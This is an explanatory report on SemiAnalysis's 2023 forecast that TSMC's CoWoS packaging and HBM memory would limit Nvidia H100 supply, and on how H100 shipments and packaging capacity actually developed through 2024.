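# SemiAnalysis's 2023 forecast that packaging and memory would limit Nvidia GPU supply, and how it turned out

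## How an H100 is made and where production can be held up

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) attributed the shortage of AI chips to limited capacity at the plants that package them and, to a lesser degree, at the makers of their memory. Their report, *AI Capacity Constraints*, which the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published on 5 July 2023, also estimated how quickly supply would grow. The supply of AI chips matters because it limits how much AI anyone can train and run. Patel and colleagues reported that OpenAI already had too few chips to deploy its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) or models that take in longer documents.

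The H100 was the main AI product of Nvidia, an American chip designer, in 2023 and 2024, and it was in high demand. It is a GPU, or graphics processing unit, a type of chip first used for video games that also suits the arithmetic of AI. It is one kind of AI accelerator, a chip built to train and run AI models. Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the H100's processor and packages it with memory chips supplied by other companies.

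### The parts

The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, sits in the middle of the package. TSMC makes it in Tainan on 4N, a customized process in its 5-nanometer (N5) family, and cuts it from a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. The die measures 814 mm², close to the maximum for a single die. Lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at once. Engineers call this the reticle limit and also use it as a unit of package size.

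The package has six positions around the logic die for stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the 80 GB H100, five positions each hold a 16 GB stack, and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon that keeps the package rigid. The H100 NVL, a variant made of two packages, uses all six positions in each. The remaining input is TSMC's CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate) manufacturing service, which joins the logic die and the memory in one package.

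No part can stand in for another, so for the 80 GB version the arithmetic of supply is simple:

H100s = the smallest of (working logic dies, HBM stacks ÷ 5, packages that the CoWoS lines can complete)

H100 output is limited by whichever part or production step can support the fewest GPUs. More of anything else only adds to a stockpile. TSMC keeps such stockpiles of logic dies, storing nearly finished wafers for its customers in what is known as a die bank until the packaging lines have room for them.

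### Why the memory has to sit so close

HBM is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with the chips stacked rather than placed side by side on a circuit board as in a PC. A stack typically has eight memory chips above a base die that acts as the controller. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias run vertically through the silicon and connect the layers. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix developed the design with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and first shipped it in 2015 for AMD's gaming cards. Gamers gained little from it, and AMD later returned to cheaper memory for those cards. Nvidia put HBM in a data-center GPU in 2016.

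The design proved more useful for AI, because a large model's parameters can fill terabytes and the processor has to fetch them from memory repeatedly. The processor may sit idle while it waits for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall. HBM partly relieves this with a connection 1,024 bits wide per stack, compared with 64 bits for a standard DDR5 memory module. The H100 has five active stacks, for a total width of 5,120 bits.

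This many wires will not fit on a circuit board, or even on the substrate under an ordinary chip package. The wires also have to be short, because sending a bit over millimeters, as in an HBM package, takes much less energy than sending it over centimeters, as in conventional memory. The interposer, a layer of very fine wiring directly beneath the logic die and the memory, meets both requirements. Almost every product with HBM therefore went through TSMC's CoWoS lines in 2023, although Patel and colleagues knew of an exception at Baidu, which had Samsung package some of its accelerators.

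### CoWoS, step by step

The H100 uses CoWoS-S, the original form of the process, which has a solid silicon interposer. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a follow-up published on 26 July, describes the sequence.

TSMC starts by coating a blank wafer with a light-sensitive film, projecting a pattern onto it and etching deep, narrow holes. It lines the holes with an insulator and a barrier metal, then fills them with copper. These are the interposer's own through-silicon vias. They will carry power up to the chips and signals down to the circuit board, but at this stage they go only partway through the wafer. TSMC then builds layers of horizontal wiring on top of them. For each layer, it lays down insulator, etches a pattern, plates copper into it and polishes off the surplus. Finally, it adds copper pillars tipped with solder to the upper surface.

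An interposer made this way contains no transistors, so Patel and colleagues object to the common practice of calling it a 65-nanometer chip. Making one still resembles chipmaking more than traditional assembly. TSMC makes both the interposer and the logic die, whereas independent packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor have to buy the silicon for comparable products from a chip factory.

Next, a machine places tested logic dies and memory stacks on the wafer's solder-tipped pillars, and an oven melts the solder to fix them there. TSMC fills the gaps beneath them with resin, which protects the joints from mechanical stress, then molds more resin around the dies and polishes the top flat. It turns the wafer over and grinds the back until the interposer is about 100 micrometers thick, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. This exposes the lower ends of the copper vias.

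In the last stage, TSMC puts solder bumps on the newly exposed side of the wafer and cuts it into pieces, each with its logic die and memory already in place. TSMC then solders each piece to a package substrate, a small, dense board whose contacts connect to the server's circuit board.

A packaging failure at this point is expensive because the logic die and memory are scrapped along with the interposer. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production, puts the yield of CoWoS-S at 95–99%, so losses are small for a mature product. Losses were a bigger worry for the newer versions of the process.

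### The three versions of CoWoS

Silicon makes a good interposer because it allows the finest wiring, but a silicon sheet 100 micrometers thick can crack or peel as it gets larger. TSMC's product-line description, *CoWoS*, gives the maximum size of a CoWoS-S interposer as 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm².

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. It costs less, and the flexible material puts less strain on the solder joints, but the wires cannot be as dense. The finest are 2 micrometers wide, with gaps of the same width. Amazon uses CoWoS-R for its Trainium2 accelerator. Patel and colleagues believed that AMD had designed its MI300 accelerator for CoWoS-R and then moved to CoWoS-S because of warping and heat.

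CoWoS-L is a compromise between the two. Most of the interposer is molded material with relatively coarse wiring, with small silicon bridges embedded only where neighboring dies need dense connections. Patel and colleagues expected production to ramp up in late 2023, but TSMC dates volume production to 2024, at a size of 3.5 reticles. Nvidia needed the larger size for Blackwell, which followed the H100's Hopper generation and puts more than one logic die in a package. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Hopper would stay on CoWoS-S while Nvidia gradually converted CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L for Blackwell. By August 2026, TSMC had 5.5-reticle packages in volume production with yields above 98%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

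### From wafers to GPUs

Analysts usually measure CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month. To convert that to a number of GPUs, one has to know how many packages fit on a wafer, and some of the press got this wrong by a factor of about two in 2023.

The mistake started from a sound report in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, *Nvidia places additional orders requiring TSMC CoWoS*, in which Ho wrote that TSMC had promised Nvidia packaging for an additional 10,000 wafers in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands* multiplied this by about 60 GPUs per wafer and got about 600,000 extra GPUs. TweakTown's *TSMC is expanding its capacity to meet the demand for NVIDIA's A100* gave the same calculation.

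A logic wafer holds roughly sixty H100 logic dies. An interposer wafer holds far fewer interposers, because each one must have room for the memory as well as the logic die. Vardaman (2025), in *Trends and Infrastructure for AI*, gives the interposer of the A100, the H100's predecessor, as about 1,600 mm². The H100's should be about the same size, because both chips have one GPU and six memory positions, and the A100's GPU is only slightly larger. Adding up the parts gives a similar figure. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 mm for each memory stack, so six stacks take up 726 mm², and the 814 mm² logic die brings the total to 1,540 mm² before any gaps.

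A standard approximation for the number of whole pieces on a round wafer of diameter *d*, where each piece has area *S*, is

N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a piece, and the second subtracts the pieces lost at the curved edge. For a 300 mm wafer:

| Piece | Area | Wafer area ÷ piece area | Lost at the edge | Whole pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
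| H100 logic die | 814 mm² | 86.8 | 23.4 | about 63 |
| Interposer with six memory positions | about 1,600 mm² | 44.2 | 16.7 | about 27 |

The formula is a little imprecise for large rectangles. A die 26 mm wide with three memory stacks on each side forms a rectangle of about 48 by 33 mm. A wafer with a 3 mm unusable rim fits 31 of these in a straight grid, or about 28 if each is a millimeter wider to allow for gaps.

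Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* also gives 28 H100s per wafer in a note on CoWoS capacity. Another note in the same work uses 28 for the working logic dies on a logic wafer, so it is not clear evidence for the packaging count. But the geometry gives the same figure, so 28 is reasonable to use. At that rate, Nvidia's 10,000 extra wafers would make about 280,000 GPUs. The error also appeared after the first stories, when 3DTested's *Nvidia reportedly selects Intel Foundry Services for GPU packaging production* converted a rumored 5,000 wafers a month into 300,000 H100s. A closer figure would have been 140,000.

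Some of the 60 dies on a logic wafer do not work. Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50–85% for advanced processes, which would leave 30 to 51 good dies. One logic wafer therefore supplies enough dies for between one and two interposer wafers, so TSMC has to process at least as many interposer wafers as logic wafers for the H100.

The number of packages made from each wafer depends on the product. AMD's MI300 has an interposer of about 60 by 50 mm, and only 16 fit on a wafer. Blackwell's packages are also much larger than the H100's, so a production line that switches to them makes fewer packages from the same number of wafers, though each package does more computing. Wafer output and GPU output therefore grow at the same rate only if the mix of products stays the same.

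Packaging also costs little compared with the price of the GPU. Epoch AI assumes CoWoS-S costs $12,000 per wafer, or about $430 per H100, and the finished GPU sold for around $30,000. Nvidia could have paid several times as much for packaging and still made money on every unit. But even with enough money, new packaging lines take time to set up, because they need complex equipment from many vendors and trained people to run it.

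### How long production takes

An H100 takes months to make, even when every input is available. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The memory must be there when packaging begins, so Nvidia needs it at least 8 weeks before the chip ships. For a GPU that shipped on 1 December 2023, TSMC would have made the logic die in mid-August and packaged it in early October.

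The logic figure is the less settled of the two. Epoch AI uses 12 weeks in its FAQ about the data and 10 in its detailed method, with a range of 8 to 14. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since the 10 weeks are counted from the completion of the wafer. Testing and cutting the logic wafer then take one to four weeks before packaging can start. The packaging figure is 8 weeks in all three places, with a range of 6 to 10. All of these are assumptions, drawn from industry sources, in a model of production in 2024 and 2025, and TSMC may have hurried or delayed particular orders in 2023.

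The 8 weeks matter when comparing capacity with sales. Epoch AI attributes two-thirds of the packaging for a quarter's shipments to the previous quarter. A packaging line that opened in November 2023 would have added almost nothing to Nvidia's shipments that year, and most of its first output would have reached customers in early 2024.

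## What SemiAnalysis predicted in July and August 2023

SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter on chips and AI and sells more detailed data to clients. Dylan Patel, Myron Xie and Gerald Wong based their July forecast on one of these data products, a model of how many AI chips each designer can get made. *Nvidia's Plans To Crush Competition* (Patel and Xie, 2023) described the model three months later. For each of eleven chip designers, the model tracks CoWoS and HBM capacity by quarter, along with dies per wafer, yields, the number of accelerators and the revenue from them. It applies the wafer-to-GPU conversion above to each company.

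The inputs come largely from people in the industry, including chip designers, server makers, chip factories, substrate suppliers and 28 equipment vendors. Epoch AI notes that TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. The equipment vendors are especially useful because they know what machines TSMC has ordered, and TSMC cannot expand without buying machines. Patel and Xie name no individual sources, so an outsider can follow the method but cannot check the input numbers.

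*Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023), a report of 20 August, forecast Nvidia's shipments, prices and earnings through fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. It combined the packaging and memory data with buyers' spending plans, records of data center buildings and their power supply, and information from server makers.

### The argument for packaging

Patel and colleagues first ruled out the logic die as the bottleneck. Sales of PCs, smartphones and ordinary data center chips had slumped, and TSMC was using less than 70% of its N5 capacity. Nvidia had no trouble getting more wafers. It had ordered a large number for the H100 and for NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs within a server, and TSMC had started making them well before it had the capacity to package them.

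These wafers went into the die bank. TSMC carries them on its own books as work in progress and records the revenue only after it finishes and delivers them. The arrangement kept TSMC's machines busy during the slump and kept the inventory off Nvidia's balance sheet. Nvidia also got a somewhat lower price for committing to buy the finished product later.

The die bank also meant that supply could grow faster. Turning blank wafers into logic dies takes months, as Patel and colleagues noted in August. A new packaging line could use the nearly finished dies in storage and add to shipments without that wait.

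Patel and colleagues described HBM as "limited, but ramping". Most versions of the H100 used HBM3. SK Hynix had started producing HBM3 in June 2022 and had over 95% of the market, so any quick increase in supply had to come mainly from that company.

SemiAnalysis called CoWoS "the real bottleneck". It reasoned that a factory that mostly serves phones and PCs can switch to AI chips when its usual customers cut their orders, as N5 had done. CoWoS and HBM already served mostly AI, so the slump elsewhere freed very little capacity, and AI customers had used up the remaining slack in the first quarter of 2023. After that, output could grow only as fast as TSMC and the memory makers added equipment.

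TSMC could do some CoWoS steps, such as plating, grinding and molding, on idle equipment for fan-out packaging, a method used mainly for smartphone processors. In June it had also opened a large packaging plant in Zhunan, with enough floor space for perhaps a million wafers a year across several packaging methods, but most of the machines were not there yet. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said a customer had just phoned to ask for a big increase in CoWoS capacity and that TSMC was still evaluating the request.

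The argument about spare capacity is persuasive, but it applies to HBM as much as to CoWoS. It explains why both were tight but not which was tighter, and the free part of the July report has no output figures for either. The case for ranking packaging as the main constraint therefore depends on SemiAnalysis's sources and paid data.

Other people in the industry gave mixed support. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), an August post based on interviews, quoted a retired semiconductor professional who also said that packaging, not wafer production, was the limit. A deep learning researcher in the same post blamed HBM, calling its manufacture a nightmare. The semiconductor professional was probably better placed to know, though by August he could have got the view from SemiAnalysis.

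### The predictions

The free parts of the three reports contain these predictions and judgments about the future:

| Date (2023) | Subject | Wording | Difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | H100 availability | "will remain sold out until Q1 of next year" | Could mean the start or the end of the quarter |
| 5 July | H100 shipments | "will be ramping to ship more 400,000 H100 GPUs per quarter" | No date, and a word seems to be missing |
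| 5 July | CoWoS-L | "expected to ramp later this year" | No volume |
| 5 July | Samsung | "expects to ship HBM3 in the second half of 2023" | Samsung's own expectation; no customer or volume |
| 5 July | SK Hynix | "remaining strongest at new-generation technologies" | No measure of strength or end date |
| 5 July | HBM3E | "expected to start to ship in Q3/Q4" | No year, though the sentence before is about 2024 |
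| 5 July | Micron's plan to lead in HBM3E in 2024 | "we find it hard to believe" | Covers both an early 2024 start and being first |
| 26 July | GPU shortage | "will last through Q2 next year" | No definition of a shortage |
| 20 August | Nvidia's cash at the end of 2024 | "equal half of Intel's current market valuation" | Depends on how much Nvidia spends |

The 400,000 figure is the only public number for H100 output, and it is less precise than it looks. The missing word is almost certainly "than". Phil Garrou, who summarized the report for the packaging site 3D InCites, also read it as more than 400,000. The lack of a date is a bigger problem. The forecast would be true whether Nvidia reached that rate in late 2023 or late 2024, but it would have been much less useful to anyone planning purchases if the later date was right.

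The two dates for the end of the shortage are also hard to reconcile. On 5 July, Patel and colleagues wrote that the H100 was sold out until the first quarter of 2024. Three weeks later, they expected GPU shortages to last through the second quarter. Both could be right, since Nvidia might have had some H100s left to sell in early 2024 while many buyers were still waiting, or they may have become more pessimistic. Wei expected the tightness to ease even later, towards the end of 2024, according to AnandTech's *TSMC* (2023).

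These dates depend on demand as well as supply, and Patel and colleagues doubted that all of the demand would last. They described companies rushing to buy GPUs for products with no proven market, and Chinese companies stocking up before the United States tightened its export controls. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was supposedly ordering more than $1 billion worth. A cloud executive told Pascal that scarcity was leading companies to hoard. The shortage could therefore end on time because buyers stopped hoarding, even if supply grew no faster than before, so the timing alone would not prove the supply forecast right.

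Patel and colleagues gave more specific reasons for doubting Micron. It had invested in a rival type of stacked memory, the Hybrid Memory Cube, and turned to HBM only in 2018. In mid-2023 it was still making HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, and could not successfully make the fastest grade. Yet its chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, said that Micron would start volume production of its next HBM in early 2024 and was aiming for a larger share of HBM than it had of ordinary DRAM. Patel and colleagues thought Micron was trying to stop being seen as a loser from the AI boom. They took Samsung's effort to catch up more seriously, citing its heavy investment and the favorable deals they had heard it was offering accelerator companies.

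The prediction about Nvidia's cash is a poor test of the GPU shipment forecast, because Nvidia could ship as many GPUs as SemiAnalysis expected and still have less cash than predicted if it bought back shares or acquired a company.

The August report is more useful on timing. Some suppliers that investors had picked as AI winners were reporting disappointing sales, which seemed to contradict a boom at Nvidia. Patel and colleagues thought that some of these companies were not benefiting from AI and that others would record the revenue later. In their deliberately exaggerated example, Nvidia orders chips in March and records the revenue in July. The server maker Super Micro records its revenue in October and reports it the following January. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, can rent out these GPUs from November. Anyone checking the forecast against company accounts therefore needs to know which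 stage of the supply chain each figure describes.

### What 400,000 H100s a quarter would require

With 28 packages per interposer wafer, the number of wafers needed each month is

400,000 ÷ (3 × 28 × packaging yield)

That is about 4,760 wafers if every package works, or 4,800 to 5,000 at the 95–99% yield that Epoch AI gives for CoWoS-S. If a wafer holds 27 to 31 packages, the range widens to 4,300–5,200. Roughly 5,000 is precise enough, given how vague the prediction is.

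Shipping 400,000 H100s a quarter would have taken about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in mid-2023. DigiTimes put that capacity at 8,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. Nvidia also needed CoWoS for the versions of the older A100 it was still selling, and other designers wanted their own share, so it could hardly have shipped that many H100s without new packaging lines.

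The logic dies placed a much smaller demand on TSMC. At 30 to 51 working dies per wafer, 400,000 H100s need 2,600 to 4,400 logic wafers a month. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced about 130,000 N5-family wafers a month in late 2023, so the H100 would have needed 2–3% of them. When Patel and colleagues wrote, more than 30% of N5 capacity was idle. Even if these estimates are well off, they support the claim that logic dies did not limit supply.

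Making 400,000 GPUs a quarter with five memory stacks each takes 2 million stacks. Most would have been HBM3 from SK Hynix, although the plug-in card version of the H100 used HBM2E, according to Pascal. This total does not show whether HBM or CoWoS was the tighter limit, because there is no figure for SK Hynix's 2023 output to compare it with.

### What only subscribers could see

Patel and colleagues offered quarterly supply estimates for 14 businesses, including Nvidia, Google, AMD and the three memory makers, but put them behind a paywall. The free part has a chart of CoWoS customers, which they warned was "not to scale or percentage", with the actual units in the paid model, so the chart can't be used to estimate Nvidia's supply in any quarter.

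Garrou reproduced a SemiAnalysis chart captioned "CoWoS quarterly output", probably the same one, but gave no unit figures from it. His article also includes forecasts of TSMC's monthly capacity, but he took those from other reports, so they cannot replace SemiAnalysis's paid numbers.

Later SemiAnalysis reports partly describe what July subscribers received. The 26 July follow-up says the earlier report covered how much CoWoS capacity Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Marvell and Amazon were asking TSMC to add. In October, Patel and Xie wrote that in July they had discussed the 2024 volumes of Amazon's and Microsoft's own chips. They also referred readers to the July report for details of how Nvidia had bought most of TSMC's CoWoS supply and then gone to the packaging firm Amkor for more. The paid forecast evidently extended into 2024 and covered some capacity outside TSMC, but none of these remarks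 includes a quarterly figure for the H100.

The similar figure in Pascal's post, about 432,000 H100s, is unrelated. It is a sum of guesses about how many GPUs companies outside China might want in total, with some double counting, not an estimate of how many Nvidia would make in a quarter.

The closest public evidence of the firm's later estimates is in the October report, where Patel and Xie wrote that Nvidia was aiming for enough supply to support more than $70 billion of data center sales in 2024. At around $30,000 each, 400,000 H100s a quarter would bring in $48 billion a year. The two figures are compatible because data center sales also include networking equipment and other GPUs. But Patel and Xie did not publish the product mix, so readers cannot convert the $70 billion into a number of H100s.

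## Packaging capacity and GPU shipments from mid-2023 to the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, TSMC had about twice as much CoWoS capacity as most forecasters had expected in June 2023. SemiAnalysis kept its own capacity forecast behind a paywall, so the forecasts below come from other firms.

### How fast capacity grew

On 22 June 2023, the market research firm TrendForce forecast 12,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of the year, then 30–40% growth in advanced packaging in 2024, according to TechPowerUp's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023). DigiTimes reported about 20,000 for the end of 2024, and later the same month it reported a lower range, which appeared in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*. JPMorgan and the Taiwanese news outlet UDN later gave much higher forecasts, which appear in TrendForce's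 *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023) and *TSMC's CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023) respectively.

| Forecaster | Date | Wafers per month, end of 2023 | Wafers per month, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | June 2023 | 12,000 | 15,600–16,800 (from the growth rate) |
| DigiTimes, first report | June 2023 | 11,000 | about 20,000 |
| DigiTimes, second report | June 2023 | 11,000 | 14,500–16,600 |
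| JPMorgan | August 2023 | – | 28,000–30,000 |
| UDN | November 2023 | about 16,000 (from the growth rate) | 35,000 |
| **Benchmarks used by Epoch AI** | later | 13,000–16,000 | 35,000–40,000 |

The forecasts for the end of 2023 were slightly low. The forecasts for 2024 were much further off, and only UDN's, the most recent, falls within the benchmark range.

TSMC had reasons for caution in mid-2023. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) on 20 July, Wei said processors for AI servers made up about 6% of the company's revenue. He expected total revenue to fall by around 10% that year, and TSMC planned to keep its capital spending near the bottom of a $32–36 billion range. Forecasters could see only the early equipment orders. Tom's Hardware reported that packaging machines took three to six months to arrive, so TSMC could keep ordering into 2024 and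 still have them by the end of that year.

Wei had said that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024. According to Epoch AI's benchmarks, it grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1 that year, and by the end of it was more than four times the mid-2023 level of 8,000 wafers a month.

The benchmarks are estimates too. Epoch AI took them from industry reports, mainly on the site SemiWiki, and assumed steady growth between year-ends. The 2024 figure has some support from Epoch AI's estimate that chips from the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024. If its chip counts are about right, TSMC could not have made those chips with much less capacity than the benchmark.

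Nvidia could have shipped 400,000 H100s a quarter without all this growth. JPMorgan estimated that Nvidia made up 60% of CoWoS demand in 2023. With 60% of DigiTimes's figure of 11,000 wafers a month, and 28 packages per wafer, Nvidia could have made about 550,000 GPUs a quarter from the end of 2023. With the 40% share that DigiTimes reported, it could have made about 370,000. A forecast of 400,000 for early 2024 would therefore have been fairly close to what other sources' capacity figures implied.

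### Why the shipment estimates disagree

Nvidia does not report quarterly unit sales, and outside estimates made in 2023 varied widely. The Financial Times, citing people close to Nvidia and TSMC, reported an estimate of about 550,000 H100s for the whole year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023*). It later reported a plan to make 1.5–2 million in 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024*).

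The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped over 300,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2023. The estimate became widely known as "900 tons" of GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware, Omdia calculated that weight by multiplying its estimate of the number of GPUs by an assumed weight of more than 3 kg each, so the tonnage is not separate evidence of how many shipped.

Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold nearly 500,000 A100s and H100s combined in the third quarter of 2023. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, leaves out the A100s. JPMorgan's estimates were higher still, at 1.8–1.9 million H100s for 2023 and 4.1–4.2 million for 2024.

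The estimates differ partly because only some include the GPUs Nvidia sold specifically for China. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that complied with American export rules, until the United States banned them in October 2023. In 2024 it replaced them with the H20, a much weaker Hopper GPU. The broadest count is from TechInsights, which put Nvidia's 2023 shipments of data center GPUs of all kinds at 3.76 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*.

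Nvidia's revenue helps narrow the range. Its data center sales from May to July 2023 were $10.3 billion, of which perhaps $8.4 billion was for computing rather than networking. Even at $27,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's price range for 2023, Omdia's 300,000 H100s would have brought in $8.1 billion, leaving almost nothing for the A100s that Nvidia was still selling. Omdia's estimate also covered April to June, and April fell in the previous fiscal quarter, when sales were much lower. The estimate makes more sense as a count of several products. Epoch AI's total for the A100, H100 and their Chinese versions in that quarter is about 274,000.

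The Financial Times figure of 550,000 H100s, by contrast, is probably too low, since the newspaper's sources gave it before most of the year's growth had happened. At about $30,700 each, that many H100s would account for $17 billion of the $38.9 billion that Nvidia earned from computing in the year to January 2024. To make up the difference, Nvidia would have had to sell well over a million A100s and A800s while it was winding down that generation.

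### Estimating shipments from revenue

Epoch AI estimates GPU shipments from Nvidia's accounts. It starts with computing revenue, subtracts software and cloud services, and splits the rest among products using Nvidia's comments to investors. It then divides each product's revenue by an estimated average price.

The calculation for fiscal 2025, which ran from about February 2024 to January 2025, shows how this works. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of computing revenue. Taking off 3% for software and cloud services leaves about $99.2 billion. Nvidia said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion, and analysts put H20 sales at about $12 billion. The remaining $76.2 billion came mostly from the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory that Nvidia introduced in 2024. Epoch AI groups the two because Nvidia did not report them separately. At its average price of $28,200:

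H100s and H200s = $76.2 billion ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.7 million

This is an average of about 675,000 a quarter. Price is the least certain input, but only a large error in it would change the conclusion about SemiAnalysis's forecast. Epoch AI's price range of $25,000–32,000 gives an average of 595,000 to 760,000 a quarter. The average would fall to 400,000 only if Nvidia had charged nearly $48,000 per GPU.

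The quarterly estimates from Epoch AI are as follows, rounded to the nearest thousand:

| Quarter | H100 and H200 | 90% interval | H800 or H20 | A100 and A800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 151,000 | 128,000–179,000 | 32,000 | 91,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 260,000 | 219,000–307,000 | 57,000 | 83,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 422,000 | 356,000–501,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Q1 2024 | 551,000 | 467,000–647,000 | 139,000 | – |
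| Q2 2024 | 649,000 | 552,000–762,000 | 224,000 | – |
| Q3 2024 | 791,000 | 676,000–930,000 | 274,000 | – |
| Q4 2024 | 681,000 | 580,000–797,000 | 325,000 | – |

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. To convert fiscal-quarter sales to calendar quarters, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter, which makes the timing slightly less accurate when sales are growing quickly.

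In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025). CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* adds that they brought in $100 billion, though it misprints the number of GPUs as four billion. Epoch AI's total for the same period is 4.3 million, about 8% higher.

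Epoch AI's GPU count is close to Nvidia's figure, but the comparison is not fully independent. Epoch AI found a bug that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices too high. Fixing it raised the count further above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI increased its price assumptions, which brought the total back to nearly what it had been. The revenue figures match less closely. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to the H100 and H200, and it has not fully explained the gap with Huang's $100 billion.

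Packaging capacity can be used to check estimates of GPU shipments without relying on prices. If Nvidia had 60% of TSMC's 8,000 wafers a month in mid-2023, at 28 packages per wafer, it could have made about 403,000 GPUs a quarter before yield losses. Epoch AI's estimate for all four product groups in the third quarter is 400,000. The match is partly luck, since a 40% share would give only 269,000, but it makes Epoch AI's estimate more believable than the much higher ones.

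### When Nvidia passed 400,000 H100s a quarter

Epoch AI's central estimate first exceeds 400,000 in the fourth quarter of 2023, but only narrowly. If its whole series is too high by the same proportion as its Hopper total, the true figure for that quarter was about 392,000. The figure for the first quarter of 2024 is much more clearly above 400,000, because the entire 90% interval is above that level and the same adjustment still leaves about 511,000.

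The other sources are less exact:

- **Omdia** did not separate the H100 from the A100 after the second quarter of 2023. Subtracting Epoch AI's 83,000 A100s and A800s from Omdia's third-quarter total leaves slightly more than 400,000, so Nvidia could have passed the mark then.
- **The Financial Times** plan for 2024 averages 375,000–500,000 a quarter. It implies that Nvidia would pass 400,000 during 2024 if annual output exceeded 1.6 million, but gives no quarter.
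- **JPMorgan's** total for 2023 averages at least 450,000 a quarter, so it implies that Nvidia passed 400,000 at some point that year.

Nvidia's quarterly shipments most likely reached 400,000 GPUs in late 2023 or early 2024, two or three quarters after SemiAnalysis made its prediction. By the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia was shipping about twice that many. This does not contradict the forecast, because SemiAnalysis wrote "more" than 400,000, but a buyer who took 400,000 as the likely peak would have greatly underestimated supply.

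Some later estimates are higher. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 1.5 million Hopper GPUs, including H20s, as an upper bound for the fourth quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's comparable total is about 1 million.

### The H100 shortage ended first

In late 2023, Omdia estimated the wait for an H100 server at 36 to 52 weeks, which suggested that H100s might stay scarce for most of 2024. A customer who ordered one at the end of November would have expected it between August and November 2024, later than either of SemiAnalysis's dates for the end of the shortage.

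Supply improved sooner than those waits suggested. TrendForce found that H100 shortages eased in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped more than twice as many H100s that quarter as in the third quarter of 2023. In September 2024, the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia had recently cut the H100's price to between $20,000 and $23,000.

This fits the 5 July prediction that the H100 would be sold out until the first quarter. The 26 July prediction of GPU shortages through the second quarter is harder to judge, because a shortage can ease without ending. It may have been a few months too pessimistic, but it was closer to what happened than the server lead times were.

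The shortage of CoWoS lasted about a year longer. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei that the problem was "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity", not of AI chips. According to AnandTech, he estimated that TSMC could meet about 80% of customers' needs and that the shortage would ease in a year and a half, around March 2025. He blamed a sudden tripling of demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

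Liu's statement is good evidence that packaging was in shorter supply than logic dies, since TSMC makes both. It is weaker evidence about HBM, which TSMC does not make. In August, JPMorgan had estimated a shortage of 20–30%, in line with Liu's figure of 80%. The bank called CoWoS a key bottleneck and said HBM was also short.

In October 2024 TSMC said that doubling its CoWoS capacity had still not been enough. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers used 98% of capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024, 99% in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second. By these estimates, Liu's date was almost exactly right, and Wei's expectation of relief towards the end of 2024 was slightly early. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* warns that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones, so the exact quarter when supply eased is uncertain.

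Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the first major bottleneck to late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's component data begin in 2024, so this does not conflict with SemiAnalysis's view of 2023.

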